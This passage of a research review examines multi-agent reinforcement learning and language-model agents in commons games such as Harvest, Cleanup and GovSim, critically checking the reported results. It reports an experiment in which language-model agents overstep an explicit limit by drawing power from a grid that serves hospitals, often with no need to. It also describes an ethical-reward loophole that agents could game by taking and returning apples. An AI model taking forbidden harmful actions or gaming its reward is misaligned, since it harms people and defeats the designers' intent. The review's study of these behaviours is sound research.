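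The size of the reward for donating also matters more than Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues claim. They write that any other positive value, such as 2.34 instead of 0.7, would lead to the same behaviour, but under the printed rules it would not. An agent with a surplus can take an apple from the box and put it back on the next step. This earns −1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.44 in ethical reward with the original value, but −1 + 0.8 × 2.34 = +0.87 with the higher one, so an agent that put ethics first would then keep taking and returning the same apple.

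The game does not meet the first condition of the guarantee, which requires a single policy to be best on both parts of the ethical reward. An agent that never takes an apple it does not need gets the best normative score, but one that keeps taking apples and returning them gets a higher evaluative score. Strictly speaking, then, the theorem does not cover the game even at 0.7. The experiment works because at that value the penalty for taking an apple is larger than the reward for returning it.

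The same condition rules out many mixes of principles. When the richest agent in the berry example picks another berry, both the total and inequality rise, so the policy that is best for utilitarianism is unlikely to be best for egalitarianism. A designer could first combine the principles into one ethical reward, for example by averaging them as PriENE does, and then calculate its weight against self-interest. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues plan to extend their method to several moral values, but so far they have tested it only with beneficence.

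## Do the results hold if the resource can run out or agents differ?

PriENE appears to be untested in games where agents can destroy their food supply and in societies where only some members follow it. Experiments with similar methods suggest that combining aims can still help if every agent has those aims. In a mixed society, one cooperative agent can keep a river clean for everyone, but it cannot save an orchard if four others strip it.

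### Why Harvest and Cleanup are dilemmas

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, the 2018 study by Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind, gives these regrowth rates for apples in Harvest:

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Forever |
| 1 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| 2 | 2% | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 5% | 20 steps |

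Suppose four apples grow in a square block, far from any others. If an agent picks one, the three left allow a new apple to grow after about 20 steps. If it picks one apple each time another grows back, it collects about 50 over an episode of 1,000 steps. If it picks all four at once, it gets only those four, and the patch stays bare. An agent that has the patch to itself does better by holding back, but in a group, others may take the apples it leaves.

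In Cleanup, apples grow in a field while waste builds up in a separate river. New waste appears with probability 0.5 per step until it covers 40 per cent of the river, and at that point apples stop growing. Each episode starts just past this limit, so nobody can eat until someone cleans. Cleaning earns no reward and takes the agent away from the field, where others pick the apples that its work made possible. (The paper's appendix gives the growth rate as 0.125 times the river's saturation, which would make apples grow fastest beside the dirtiest river. This must be a slip, because the main text has waste slowing growth.)

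PriENE's sanctions would guide agents poorly in both games, because they compare well-being just before and just after an act. If the poorest agent picks the last apple in a patch, total and minimum well-being rise and inequality falls, so the agent receives the full bonus of 0.4 even though it has destroyed the patch. An agent that cleans the river doesn't immediately change anyone's well-being, so it receives a sanction of zero. Q-learning can in principle connect an act with losses hundreds of steps later, but here the sanction would counteract that learning.

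### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues gave agents a dislike of inequality, using a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Each agent learns from

$$U_i = r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,0)$$

where *r*ᵢ is the agent's own reward at this step and *e*ᵢ is a running total in which older rewards count for less. The first penalty, with strength α, applies when others are ahead, and Hughes and colleagues compare it to envy. The second, with strength β, applies when the agent itself is ahead, and they compare it to guilt. Their best results came with α at 5 and β at 0.05. If four agents have running totals of 6, 3, 2 and 1, envy costs the poorest 5 × (5 + 2 + 1)/3 = 13.3 points at that step, while guilt costs the richest 0.05 × (3 + 4 + 5)/3 = 0.2.

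When tested separately in societies of five agents, guilt and envy each worked in only one of the games. In Cleanup, guilt led two of the five agents to clean regularly, which produced a large harvest, while envy did not help. Cleaning quickly reduces an agent's guilt because it creates apples for the others.

In Harvest, guilt helped only a little. Envy helped much more, even when only one agent in five had it. Agents in these games can fine each other by firing a beam that takes 1 point from the agent that fires it and 50 from its target. The envious agent fined those who picked too much, so the apples lasted, but the fines destroyed a huge amount of reward. This is levelling down in practice, since a fine takes points from both agents and gives them to nobody, although it protects later harvests.

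When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties for guilt or envy, the benefit disappeared. They conclude that a dislike of inequality works as an early warning. An agent that over-picks gets ahead of the others at once, long before the trees are bare, so a penalty for being ahead or a fine from an envious neighbour arrives in time for it to learn. But the warning works only if some agents over-pick more than others, because if all five strip the trees at the same speed, nobody is ahead and no agent feels guilt or envy.

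### Altruism and fairness in one reward

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, by Yu Wei and colleagues at the University of Tokyo, comes closer to the question of whether a mix beats its parts. For two agents, the combined reward is a weighted power mean of their future returns:

$$u=\left(a\,R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho}+(1-a)\,R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

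A lower *a* makes the agent more altruistic, and a lower ρ makes it care more about equality. Wei and colleagues set *a* to 0.3 in both games, so that an agent gives more weight to the other's return than to its own. The effect of ρ is clear from three ways of dividing 10 points:

| Own return | Other's return | Altruism only (ρ = 1) | With fairness (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 0.02 |
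| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 1.7 |

With altruism alone, the agent would rather give everything away than share equally. With fairness added, equal shares score highest of the three.

Wei and colleagues trained ten pairs of each kind of agent in a hard version of Cleanup, where half of all cleaning attempts fail. The best score for both equality and evenness of cleaning is 1.

| Agents | Reward per step | Equality | Evenness of cleaning | Pairs in which both cleaned |
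|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 9 of 10 |
| Utilitarian | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2 of 10 |
| Egoist | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

In every utilitarian pair, one agent cleaned and the other picked nearly all the apples. A utilitarian would not object to this arrangement in itself, but these pairs also produced 42 per cent less than pairs given the combined reward.

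Wei and colleagues also varied the two aims separately. Stronger altruism made the agents clean more, but at the extreme, equality collapsed. Stronger fairness spread the rewards and the work more evenly and hardly changed the total amount of cleaning. Each aim therefore had a benefit in this game that the other lacked, which is better evidence for mixing than PriENE's averages, though still limited. The societies had only two members, and Wei and colleagues chose *a* and ρ by searching for good values. Their agents also judged future returns, while the inequity-averse agents judged past rewards, so part of the advantage over those agents may come from looking ahead.

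In Harvest, the combined reward again did best, with 0.72 points per step, against 0.58 for utilitarians, 0.49 for egoists and 0.43 for inequity-averse agents. This comparison used a single random seed. The egoists had the highest equality score, 0.99, because both agents stripped the trees about equally. When Wei and colleagues strengthened only the concern for fairness in a test with five agents, the harvest still declined, even at an extreme setting. In their test with two agents, stronger altruism prevented the decline.

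### Selfish agents and two shared policies

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Egoism, utilitarianism and egalitarianism in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, leave each agent's own reward selfish and place the other two principles in a shared controller, which they call a federation. They extended the method in *Beyond Mandatory Federations* (2025). With *r̄* for the average reward of all agents at a step, the three objectives are:

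$$J_i^{\text{ego}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_i^t\Big]\qquad J^{\text{uti}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t \bar r^{\,t}\Big]\qquad J^{\text{ega}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\frac1N\sum_i\big(r_i^t-\bar r^{\,t}\big)^2\Big]$$

The overall aim for agent *i* is the weighted sum

$$J_i=J_i^{\text{ego}}+\lambda_u J^{\text{uti}}+\lambda_e J^{\text{ega}}$$

In the games below, λᵤ is 1 and λₑ is 0.1. The agents do not add these terms to their rewards, as PriENE's agents do. The federation instead trains two shared policies, one utilitarian and one egalitarian, and each agent pays a penalty for moving away from them. If θᵢ stands for the numbers inside agent *i*'s policy network, ω for those of the utilitarian policy and ω̄ for those of the egalitarian one, the agent maximises

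$$J_i^{\text{ego}}(\theta_i)-\frac{\lambda_u}{2}\lVert\theta_i-\omega\rVert^2-\frac{\lambda_e}{2}\lVert\theta_i-\bar\omega\rVert^2$$

If a policy were a single number, selfishness alone might set it to 10, the utilitarian policy to 4 and the egalitarian policy to 0. If the selfish return falls by half the squared distance from 10, the best compromise is (10 + 4 + 0.1 × 0)/2.1, or about 6.7. The federation also moves its utilitarian policy towards the agents' policies and the egalitarian one. The egalitarian policy trains only on *J*ᵉᵍᵃ, with a bonus for varied behaviour.

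*J*ᵉᵍᵃ compares rewards only within single steps, so it penalizes taking turns as much as one agent taking everything. Suppose one of two agents eats an apple at the first step and the other eats one at the second. Ignoring the discount, the penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The penalty is also 0.5 if the first agent eats both apples. *J*ᵉᵍᵃ is highest when nobody eats. The small λₑ limits the effect of these flaws.

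Dong and colleagues prove that training converges and that the agents' policies are, on average, within a fixed distance of the utilitarian one. The proof requires λᵤ to be larger than 2√2(λₑ + *L*), where *L* limits how sharply the slope of the selfish objective can change. With their weights, *L* must be below about 0.25. The theorem does not show that the resulting policy is fair.

### Results with three and five agents

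The 2025 paper compares the original method with two variants. In the flexible federation, only some agents take part. In the local version, agents exchange their policies or learning updates directly, without a central controller. The paper reports its results for Cleanup and Harvest only as curves and bar charts, so readers can see which method did better but not precisely by how much.

With three agents and with five, both variants had higher total rewards in Cleanup and Harvest than the other methods in the main comparison, which included inequity aversion and a reward based on the group average. Their ratio of standard deviation to mean reward was low, about the same as the original federation's. This ratio becomes very large when the average reward is close to zero, which can happen in games with heavy fines, so the other methods' high ratios may partly reflect low average rewards.

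One of the methods that failed, IDQN-MIN, trains on a minimum-based reward. Dong and colleagues found that it did not learn an efficient policy in either game. If the method takes the minimum at each step, the reward stays at zero unless all five agents eat an apple at once, which would explain the failure. RAWL·E avoids this problem because it uses accumulated well-being, which a single berry can raise for the worst-off agent. The failure is therefore evidence against one way of coding maximin, not against maximin itself.

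Dong and colleagues also tested the methods in three simpler games about limited resources. In Job Scheduling, where agents compete for a single resource, the group-average reward and a method called SOTO produced more equal rewards than either federation variant. Dong and colleagues suspect that, with only one resource, a federation cannot effectively penalise greedy agents unless it changes their rewards directly. The fairer methods had lower totals, however, so there is a trade-off between equality and the total. In all three games, purely selfish learners matched the flexible federation's total, so the games are a weak test of cooperation.

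In the local version, agents average their policies with their neighbours' and then improve them using their own selfish rewards. The update takes no account of total reward or equality, yet in Cleanup and Harvest this version did about as well as those with utilitarian and egalitarian policies. This is hard to explain if the principles produced these results. The benefit may come largely from agents learning from one another's experience and becoming alike.

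### What happened to agents outside the federation?

In the three simpler games, Dong and colleagues enrolled only half the agents in the flexible federation. The others earned less on average, though the paper again shows this only in graphs. Total rewards were also lower than in the original federation, which everyone had to join. Dong and colleagues conclude that opting out reduces an agent's own reward, which would give agents a reason to join voluntary schemes.

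The experiment gives only weak support for this. The researchers decided who took part and left free entry and exit during training to future work, so no agent could choose to stay out for its own gain. They report the comparison for games where a free-rider could gain little from the members. In Harvest, by contrast, an outsider could pick the apples that members had left to regrow, and in Cleanup it could leave the cleaning to them.

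In the printed pseudocode, the line that saves an agent's newly learned policy appears only in the branch for participants. If the program works the same way, outsiders earned less partly because they never kept what they had learned. Checking the published code should settle this.

### Judging others by one's own rewards

Hughes and colleagues let every agent see the others' smoothed rewards, and a federation needs everyone's rewards to train its shared policies. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) remove the need for access to others' rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the same model to the other agents' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place. It feeds these estimates into a preference such as inequity aversion or simple benevolence.

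In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents that used such estimates produced more than agents that saw the true rewards, and their worst-off member received more than twice as much. In Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards had the highest total, but one agent received nearly all of the extra.

Mohamed and colleagues found that the most productive settings often left one agent with almost nothing, because someone has to do the unrewarded work. That agent cannot be identified from the total. In a third game, Escape Room, some agents must pull a lever at a loss to themselves so that others can leave. Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a ledger of everyone's estimated returns over many episodes, which is used to discount further gains for agents already ahead. With the ledger, the agents shared the lever-pulling role instead of always leaving it to the same ones. PriENE's agents have no memory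 of this kind, so an agent that did badly in one episode gets no priority in the next.

### Courage, generosity and honesty

*Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) gives agents character traits instead of principles about outcomes. Its simulation, BridgeWorld, has 100 agents on a central island. Each day they cross bridges to four other islands, only one of which has food. An agent that finds it gains 1.25 units, and every agent eats 1 unit a day. On each crossing, an agent has a 10 per cent chance of falling into the water, where it drowns unless another agent rescues it.

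Agents can ask each other where the food is, call for help and beg. Their responses depend on three virtues, each a number from −1 to +1. Courage ranges from cowardice to recklessness, generosity from selfishness to selflessness, and honesty from deceit to truthfulness. A learning rule adjusts these numbers according to what the agent values.

The rescue rule shows why a middle level of courage can be best. The current's strength is a random number between −1 and +1, and an agent attempts a rescue if its courage is higher than that number. Stronger currents make failure more likely, and a failed rescue kills both agents. If everyone has a courage of −1, nobody attempts a rescue and one agent dies per fall. If everyone has a courage of +1, somebody always tries, but half the attempts fail, so the average is again one death per fall. At a courage of 0, agents attempt only the safer half of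 rescues, and the average drops to 0.75 deaths, the lowest possible.

Stenseke ran each kind of society ten times for 1,000 days. His graphs divide deaths per day by five, and he must have divided the deaths in the table of results by five too, because about ten agents fall each day and selfish agents let them drown. The last column multiplies by five to recover deaths per day.

| What the agents value | Reported death rate | Implied deaths per day |
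|---|---|---|
| Own survival only | 3.04 | 15.2 |
| Nothing (no learning) | 2.45 | 12.3 |
| Praise and avoiding blame | 2.22 | 11.1 |
| A mix of selfish and selfless aims | 1.84 | 9.2 |
| The same mix, also copying successful agents | 1.80 | 9.0 |

The mixed society did best. Agents that sought praise became too self-sacrificing because others praised them for dangerous rescues and for giving away food they needed themselves. Copying successful agents helped the mixed society slightly but raised the selfish society's death rate to 4.08, because the agents that scored highest by selfish standards were the worst to imitate.

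The table has no purely selfless society, so it does not show whether the mix does better than both of its parts. Agents in BridgeWorld cannot use up the food, because everyone who reaches the right island gets a full share. Stenseke calls it a tragedy of the commons, but the tragedy comes from many separate refusals to help. He also gave all the agents in a society the same values, so he did not test what happens when selfish and helpful agents live together.

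### When agents can choose their partners

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, mixed agents that follow different ethical principles. In each of 30,000 episodes, each of the 16 agents sees what every agent did last and picks a partner. The pair then plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

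Tennant and colleagues used nine types of agent. One is selfish, and four each follow one principle, which is utilitarianism, equality, kindness or a deontological rule. Under the deontological rule, an agent loses 5 points if it defects against someone who cooperated last time. The remaining four types each pursue the opposite of one of these principles. Each society has eight agents of one type and one of each other type, and the researchers ran every society 20 times.

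With a utilitarian or kind majority, about 70 per cent of agents cooperated by the end. These societies were also among the best for the worse-off player in each pair, who got about 1.5 points on average. A majority of equality-seekers produced the most equal payoffs, but half of that equality came from pairs where both players defected. Even so, the lone selfish agent learned to cooperate most with this majority, nearly 40 per cent of the time. An equality-seeker gains by matching its partner's move, so defecting against it probably earns fewer points.

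The deontological agents show that a narrow rule can backfire. They almost always cooperated, but they learned to choose partners that had just defected, because with such partners they could never break their rule. Those partners exploited them repeatedly, and deontological agents earned the lowest game rewards of any type. Cooperation in their society stayed at about 60 per cent. A sanction based on outcomes, like PriENE's, would at least reflect that some agents were losing.

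Every society in this study contained all nine types, so the results do not show whether a diverse society does better than a uniform one. Tennant and colleagues cite a 2020 study of that question by McKee and colleagues, in which societies of altruists earned more in total but shared their earnings less equally, while agents trained in diverse societies learned policies that worked well in many different situations.

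A game without a physical resource is good for studying who seeks out whom and who exploits whom, because each payoff depends on only two moves. But in such a game, exploitation doesn't use anything up, and no agent starves. More importantly, agents can protect themselves by avoiding defectors. This doesn't work in a shared orchard, where a greedy agent leaves fewer apples for everyone, including agents that avoid it.

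### One cooperator among five

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested mixed societies in games with a shared resource, with five different language models each controlling one agent. The agents had to work out hidden rules, such as which tools clean which waste, over five trials of up to 400 steps. None had an ethical principle to follow, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 behaved more cooperatively than the others.

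In the version of Cleanup with a mixed team, Claude kept cleaning while two other models almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team. But Claude earned far less than it did on the all-Claude team, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

In Harvest, Claude playing among copies of itself left apples to regrow and kept the orchard alive much longer than other teams did, though not to the end of a trial. In the mixed team, it gave up on this, and the orchard ran out as early as it did for the other models. One of Claude's notes reads, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." Guo and colleagues used only three sets of hidden rules and show these comparisons as graphs, but the contrast between Cleanup and Harvest fits how the games work. Apples in Cleanup depend on how much cleaning gets done, even if one agent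 does most of it. The orchard in Harvest survives only if total picking stays low, and when one agent picks less, the others can take more. The envious agent in the 2018 experiment could protect the trees alone because it fined the others instead of only picking less itself.

*The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (2026) derives a threshold for collapse in a mathematical model where one responsible population shares a resource with several greedy ones. The resource collapses if the greedy populations together consume more than the responsible one can restore. For example, if the responsible population can restore 3 units in a given time and each greedy one consumes 0.9, the resource can survive three greedy populations if the responsible one follows a suitable policy, but it cannot survive four.

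## Do ethical instructions help language-model agents share a resource?

In the best-known game of this kind, adding one sentence about what happens if everyone overfishes made societies of language models last four months longer on average. But the sentence also reveals how much the agents can safely catch, so it may help by supplying the arithmetic rather than by prompting ethical reasoning. None of the main experiments compares agents that follow several principles of fairness with agents that follow one.

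Unlike the learning agents above, these agents do not learn from rewards during the game. Researchers write the rules, the goal and any principle into a prompt, the text that a model reads before it acts. A sanction of 0.4 can be compared directly with the reward for a berry, but nobody knows in advance how much weight a model will give a sentence about fairness relative to one about income. The agents can usually also talk, so one can propose a limit and the others can agree to it.

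### Five fishermen and a lake

Piatti and colleagues built three versions of GovSim with the same mathematics. Five copies of one model catch fish from a lake, graze flocks on a pasture, or make widgets that pollute a river. As in the lake described earlier, what remains each month doubles, up to 100 units, and a stock below 5 collapses for good. Each month the agents privately choose how much to take, learn what everyone took, and then discuss it. Their instructions are to maximise their own long-run income, so they start out self-interested but far-sighted.

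Most of the 15 models failed, and the smaller ones usually emptied the stock in the first month. GPT-4o did best, lasting all 12 months in 53 per cent of runs. It survived all five fishing runs but only three of the ten others, although the underlying mathematics is the same. Piatti and colleagues suggest that fishing is easier because the agents have only one quantity to track. Overuse rose by 22 per cent when the better models could not communicate. When a greedy newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

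### Ethics or arithmetic?

The ethical instruction draws on universalisation, an idea associated with Immanuel Kant, in which people judge an act by considering what would happen if everybody did it. Piatti and colleagues warned each agent, in a sentence added to its memory, that the stock would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. On average, survival time rose by four months and each agent's catch rose by 29 units, out of a possible 120.

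The stated amount is the sustainability threshold, which is 50 tons for the whole group when the lake is full. A warning against taking more than 50 tons each would be useless, because five agents would empty the lake by taking 20 tons each. The pollution prompt gives the figure as 10, so the agents probably saw their individual share. If so, the sentence gave them the exact amount to take.

Curvo and colleagues repeated the fishing version with three runs per model and confirmed both main results. Only the strongest models succeeded unaided, and the added sentence enabled many of the others to succeed.

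| Model | Months survived, without | Months survived, with | Catch per agent, without | Catch per agent, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 120.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 29.3 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 74.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 6.7 | 27.3 | 51.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 32.7 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 71.3 | 115.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 119.4 | 120.0 |

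The GPT-4o result is the best evidence that arithmetic matters. These agents already survived without the sentence, but they were too cautious and caught only about 6 tons each per month. With it, they caught nearly 10. This 63 per cent increase is much easier to explain by knowledge of the safe limit than by an appeal to restraint. A separate test also supports this. Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a sustainable catch on their own, and accuracy on this task accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in how long the models' societies survived.

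The story used to present the game also affects whether agents survive. Curvo and colleagues describe their game about housemates and rubbish as mathematically equivalent to the fishing game. Of the 11 models they tested in both, three survived every fishing run and eight survived every rubbish run without an ethical sentence. With the universalisation sentence, six survived every fishing run. The housemates sometimes discussed taking turns, which the fishermen never did. The researchers suggest that the models learned this from human writing about chores.

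Advice from other agents can replace an ethical instruction if it comes before the fish stock collapses. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished in the first month but then accepted a limit of 10 tons in the discussion, and the stock lasted the full year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the stock lasted that long in only one run in three. With three, it collapsed after a month, because the agents cannot talk until after the first harvest.

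### Do newer models manage better?

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harder version of the fishery. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings cannot cover this. A full lake can safely supply 50 units per round, and the agents need 35 in total. In runs with a full lake, at least one agent was still fishing after 12 rounds in 72.5 per cent of cases, and the society lasted with no agent starving in 52.5 per cent.

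These models did much better than most of those from 2024, though the rules differ too much for an exact comparison. They still often failed when there was enough for everyone. None of the eight was among the strongest models of late 2026, so the results do not show what the strongest models can do. In the orchard experiment described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 left apples to regrow when it played with copies of itself but stopped doing so in groups that included other models.

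In another condition, Rehm let the agents write laws as short programs and vote on them. The rate of survival without starvation rose to 75 per cent, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake shrank until it could safely supply only 28 units, the rate was 2.5 per cent with laws and zero without. Letting the agents reason at greater length and giving the community a starting treasury of 100 units each raised the rate to 27.5 per cent. All 11 successes with longer reasoning involved removing members, whereas all five agents stayed alive in ten of the 11 successes with the treasury.

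Longer reasoning does not always help. *Draining the Energy Commons*, a 2026 study of agents that share an energy supply, cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation and capable models failed to coordinate even when they would have lost nothing by doing so.

### The battery and the forbidden grid

Agents in GovSim can harm only one another, but in *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), agents can also survive by harming people. Four copies of a model try to last 13 turns, and each loses one unit of power per turn. They can draw from a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a city grid. The prompt warns that the grid powers hospitals and homes, and that using it harms people and is "a major ethical violation".

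Mohammadi and Yavari calculate that an agent needs 12.5 units to survive. In the scarce condition, each of the four agents starts with 10 units and the battery holds another 10, so all four survive if each draws 2.5. In the other two conditions, each agent starts with 15 or 30 units, which is already enough to survive.

The 11 models differed widely in how often they used the grid. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used it. Qwen-2.5-72B used it 19.7 times per run when each agent started with 30 units, and 31.3 times (about 60 per cent of all turns) under scarcity. One use per agent would have been more than enough, so need cannot explain Qwen's heavy use. Agents almost never gave power to one another, and even the models that did not use the grid failed to share the battery well enough for every agent to survive.

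Mohammadi and Yavari then tried two ways of adding guilt, using two of the models that had used the grid heavily. In one, they told the agent in advance that it feels guilty when it uses the grid and wants to make amends. In the other, they gave the agent a message with much the same wording, but only after it had used the grid. A third condition added a written memory of each offence. The table gives the average number of uses per run. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the reported rates, assuming that all four agents lasted 13 turns.

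| Starting power | Model | No guilt text | In advance | After the act | After the act, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | about 24 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| 30 | Qwen-2.5-72B | 19.7 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 15 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | about 34 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| 15 | Qwen-2.5-72B | about 28 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| 10 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | about 36 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| 10 | Qwen-2.5-72B | 31.3 | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |

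Moral text clearly changed what these agents did, even though the original prompt already condemned using the grid. Mohammadi and Yavari conclude that the advance instruction is far less effective than the later message, but this holds only for Qwen under scarcity. In the other five rows, the two are close or the instruction does better. The later message has a clearer advantage when the agents also keep a memory.

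Guilt may not be the cause of the message's effect, because the message also reminds an agent of what it has just done, when it has just gained 10 units of power. A neutral message, such as a note that the agent used the grid last turn and now has enough power, would test whether guilt matters.

### Negotiating over hospital beds

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tests the principles closest to those in this report. Two agents negotiate for three rounds over how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, drugs, nursing hours and operations among eight patients. Before it argues, the first agent receives passages from philosophical works, such as Mill for utilitarianism or Rawls for maximin. The second agent either has no framework or has instructions to discriminate by race, age, wealth and other traits. The study has 600 debates, one for each combination of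 six frameworks, 50 groups of patients and two kinds of opponent.

Chaki and colleagues count a patient's need for a resource as met if the patient gets any of it, so one hour of nursing counts as much as twelve. Each patient's score is the share of needed resources that meet this test. They also compute six fairness measures. The utilitarian measure adds up the patients' scores, weighted by their chance of survival, and the Rawlsian measure is the lowest score. The egalitarian measure is the Gini index of nursing hours. Two more give extra weight to disadvantaged or vulnerable patients, and the sixth is how much patients' scores vary.

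The table shows how the first agent's final proposals scored when its opponent had no framework. Prioritarianism here gives extra weight to the worse-off, and care ethics stresses dependency and relationships. The results table has no row for the sixth framework, libertarianism.

| Framework | Utilitarian score (higher is better) | Lowest patient score (higher is better) | Gini index (lower is better) |
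|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5.17 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Egalitarian | 5.11 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Rawlsian | 4.94 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Prioritarian | 5.54 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Care ethics | 5.40 | 0.70 | 0.13 |

The utilitarian, egalitarian and Rawlsian agents each did worse on their own measure than an agent with a different framework, much as PriENE's maximin society did not have the highest minimum. Chaki and colleagues attribute their agents' results to biases in the models. The agents may also have read the wrong passages. In the one debate printed in detail, the utilitarian agent's searches included terms such as "maximin" and "relational care".

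Chaki and colleagues do not establish their claim that negotiation can produce a fairer joint allocation than either agent would have reached alone. They score the two agents' final proposals separately and include no agent that works alone. The Rawlsian agent's lowest patient score was 0.59 against the discriminating opponent and 0.67 against the neutral one. The discriminating opponent's own proposals scored only 0.06.

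In the printed debate, negotiation made the allocation worse. The lowest patient score fell from 0.50 in the first agent's opening proposal to 0.25 at the end, and the Gini index rose from 0.19 to 0.22. Both agents also ended up allocating more of one drug than the hospital had. Chaki and colleagues call this a negative example. A fair test of negotiation would have the first agent revise its proposal three times alone, using the same passages, and compare the result with a single allocation that both agents agreed on.

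### Separating the principle from the prompt

Instructions that contain no moral principle can also improve how agents share. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a study of unequal power among language models, cites earlier work in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences used a common resource more sustainably. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested two prompts on GovSim agents that could not talk to each other. One had each agent predict what the others would do. The other had each agent use the situation and its assigned role to work out how to divide the task, and this raised the total gain from 207 to 400.

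Rehm shows that moral wording can change how agents vote even when the facts stay the same. He gave models the same law, which would permanently remove one named agent, and varied only a short note beneath it. When the lake could not feed everyone, agents voted for their own removal 34 per cent of the time with no note, 91 per cent with a note about duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent with a note about self-interest. Explaining the shortage of fish had little effect. The agents reported ethical concern on more than 90 per cent of ballots whichever note they read, so their stated concern was a poor predictor of their votes.

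The same method would work for universalisation, with four versions of the GovSim prompt that are equally long:

| Added text | States the safe catch? | Asks "what if everyone did that?" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | No | No |
| Safe catch only | Yes | No |
| Question only | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

If agents given only the safe catch do as well as agents given both the safe catch and the question, the benefit comes from knowing the safe catch. If the question helps on its own, it could still work by making agents think ahead. A fifth version should test this by asking agents to consider next month's stock without mentioning everyone else.

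To test a mix of principles, researchers would tell every agent the safe catch, then compare agents given each principle alone, all the principles together, or a neutral text of the same length. The ordinary GovSim lake is poorly suited to this test because its five fishermen have the same needs and opportunities. A catch of 10 tons each satisfies utilitarianism, maximin and egalitarianism, so agents given all three have no conflict to resolve.

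Rehm's shrunken lake would be more informative because a strict egalitarian and a utilitarian would give different advice about it. The lake can supply 28 units to five agents that need 7 each. Equal shares of 5.6 would starve all five once their savings ran out, while giving four agents 7 each would leave the fifth to starve.
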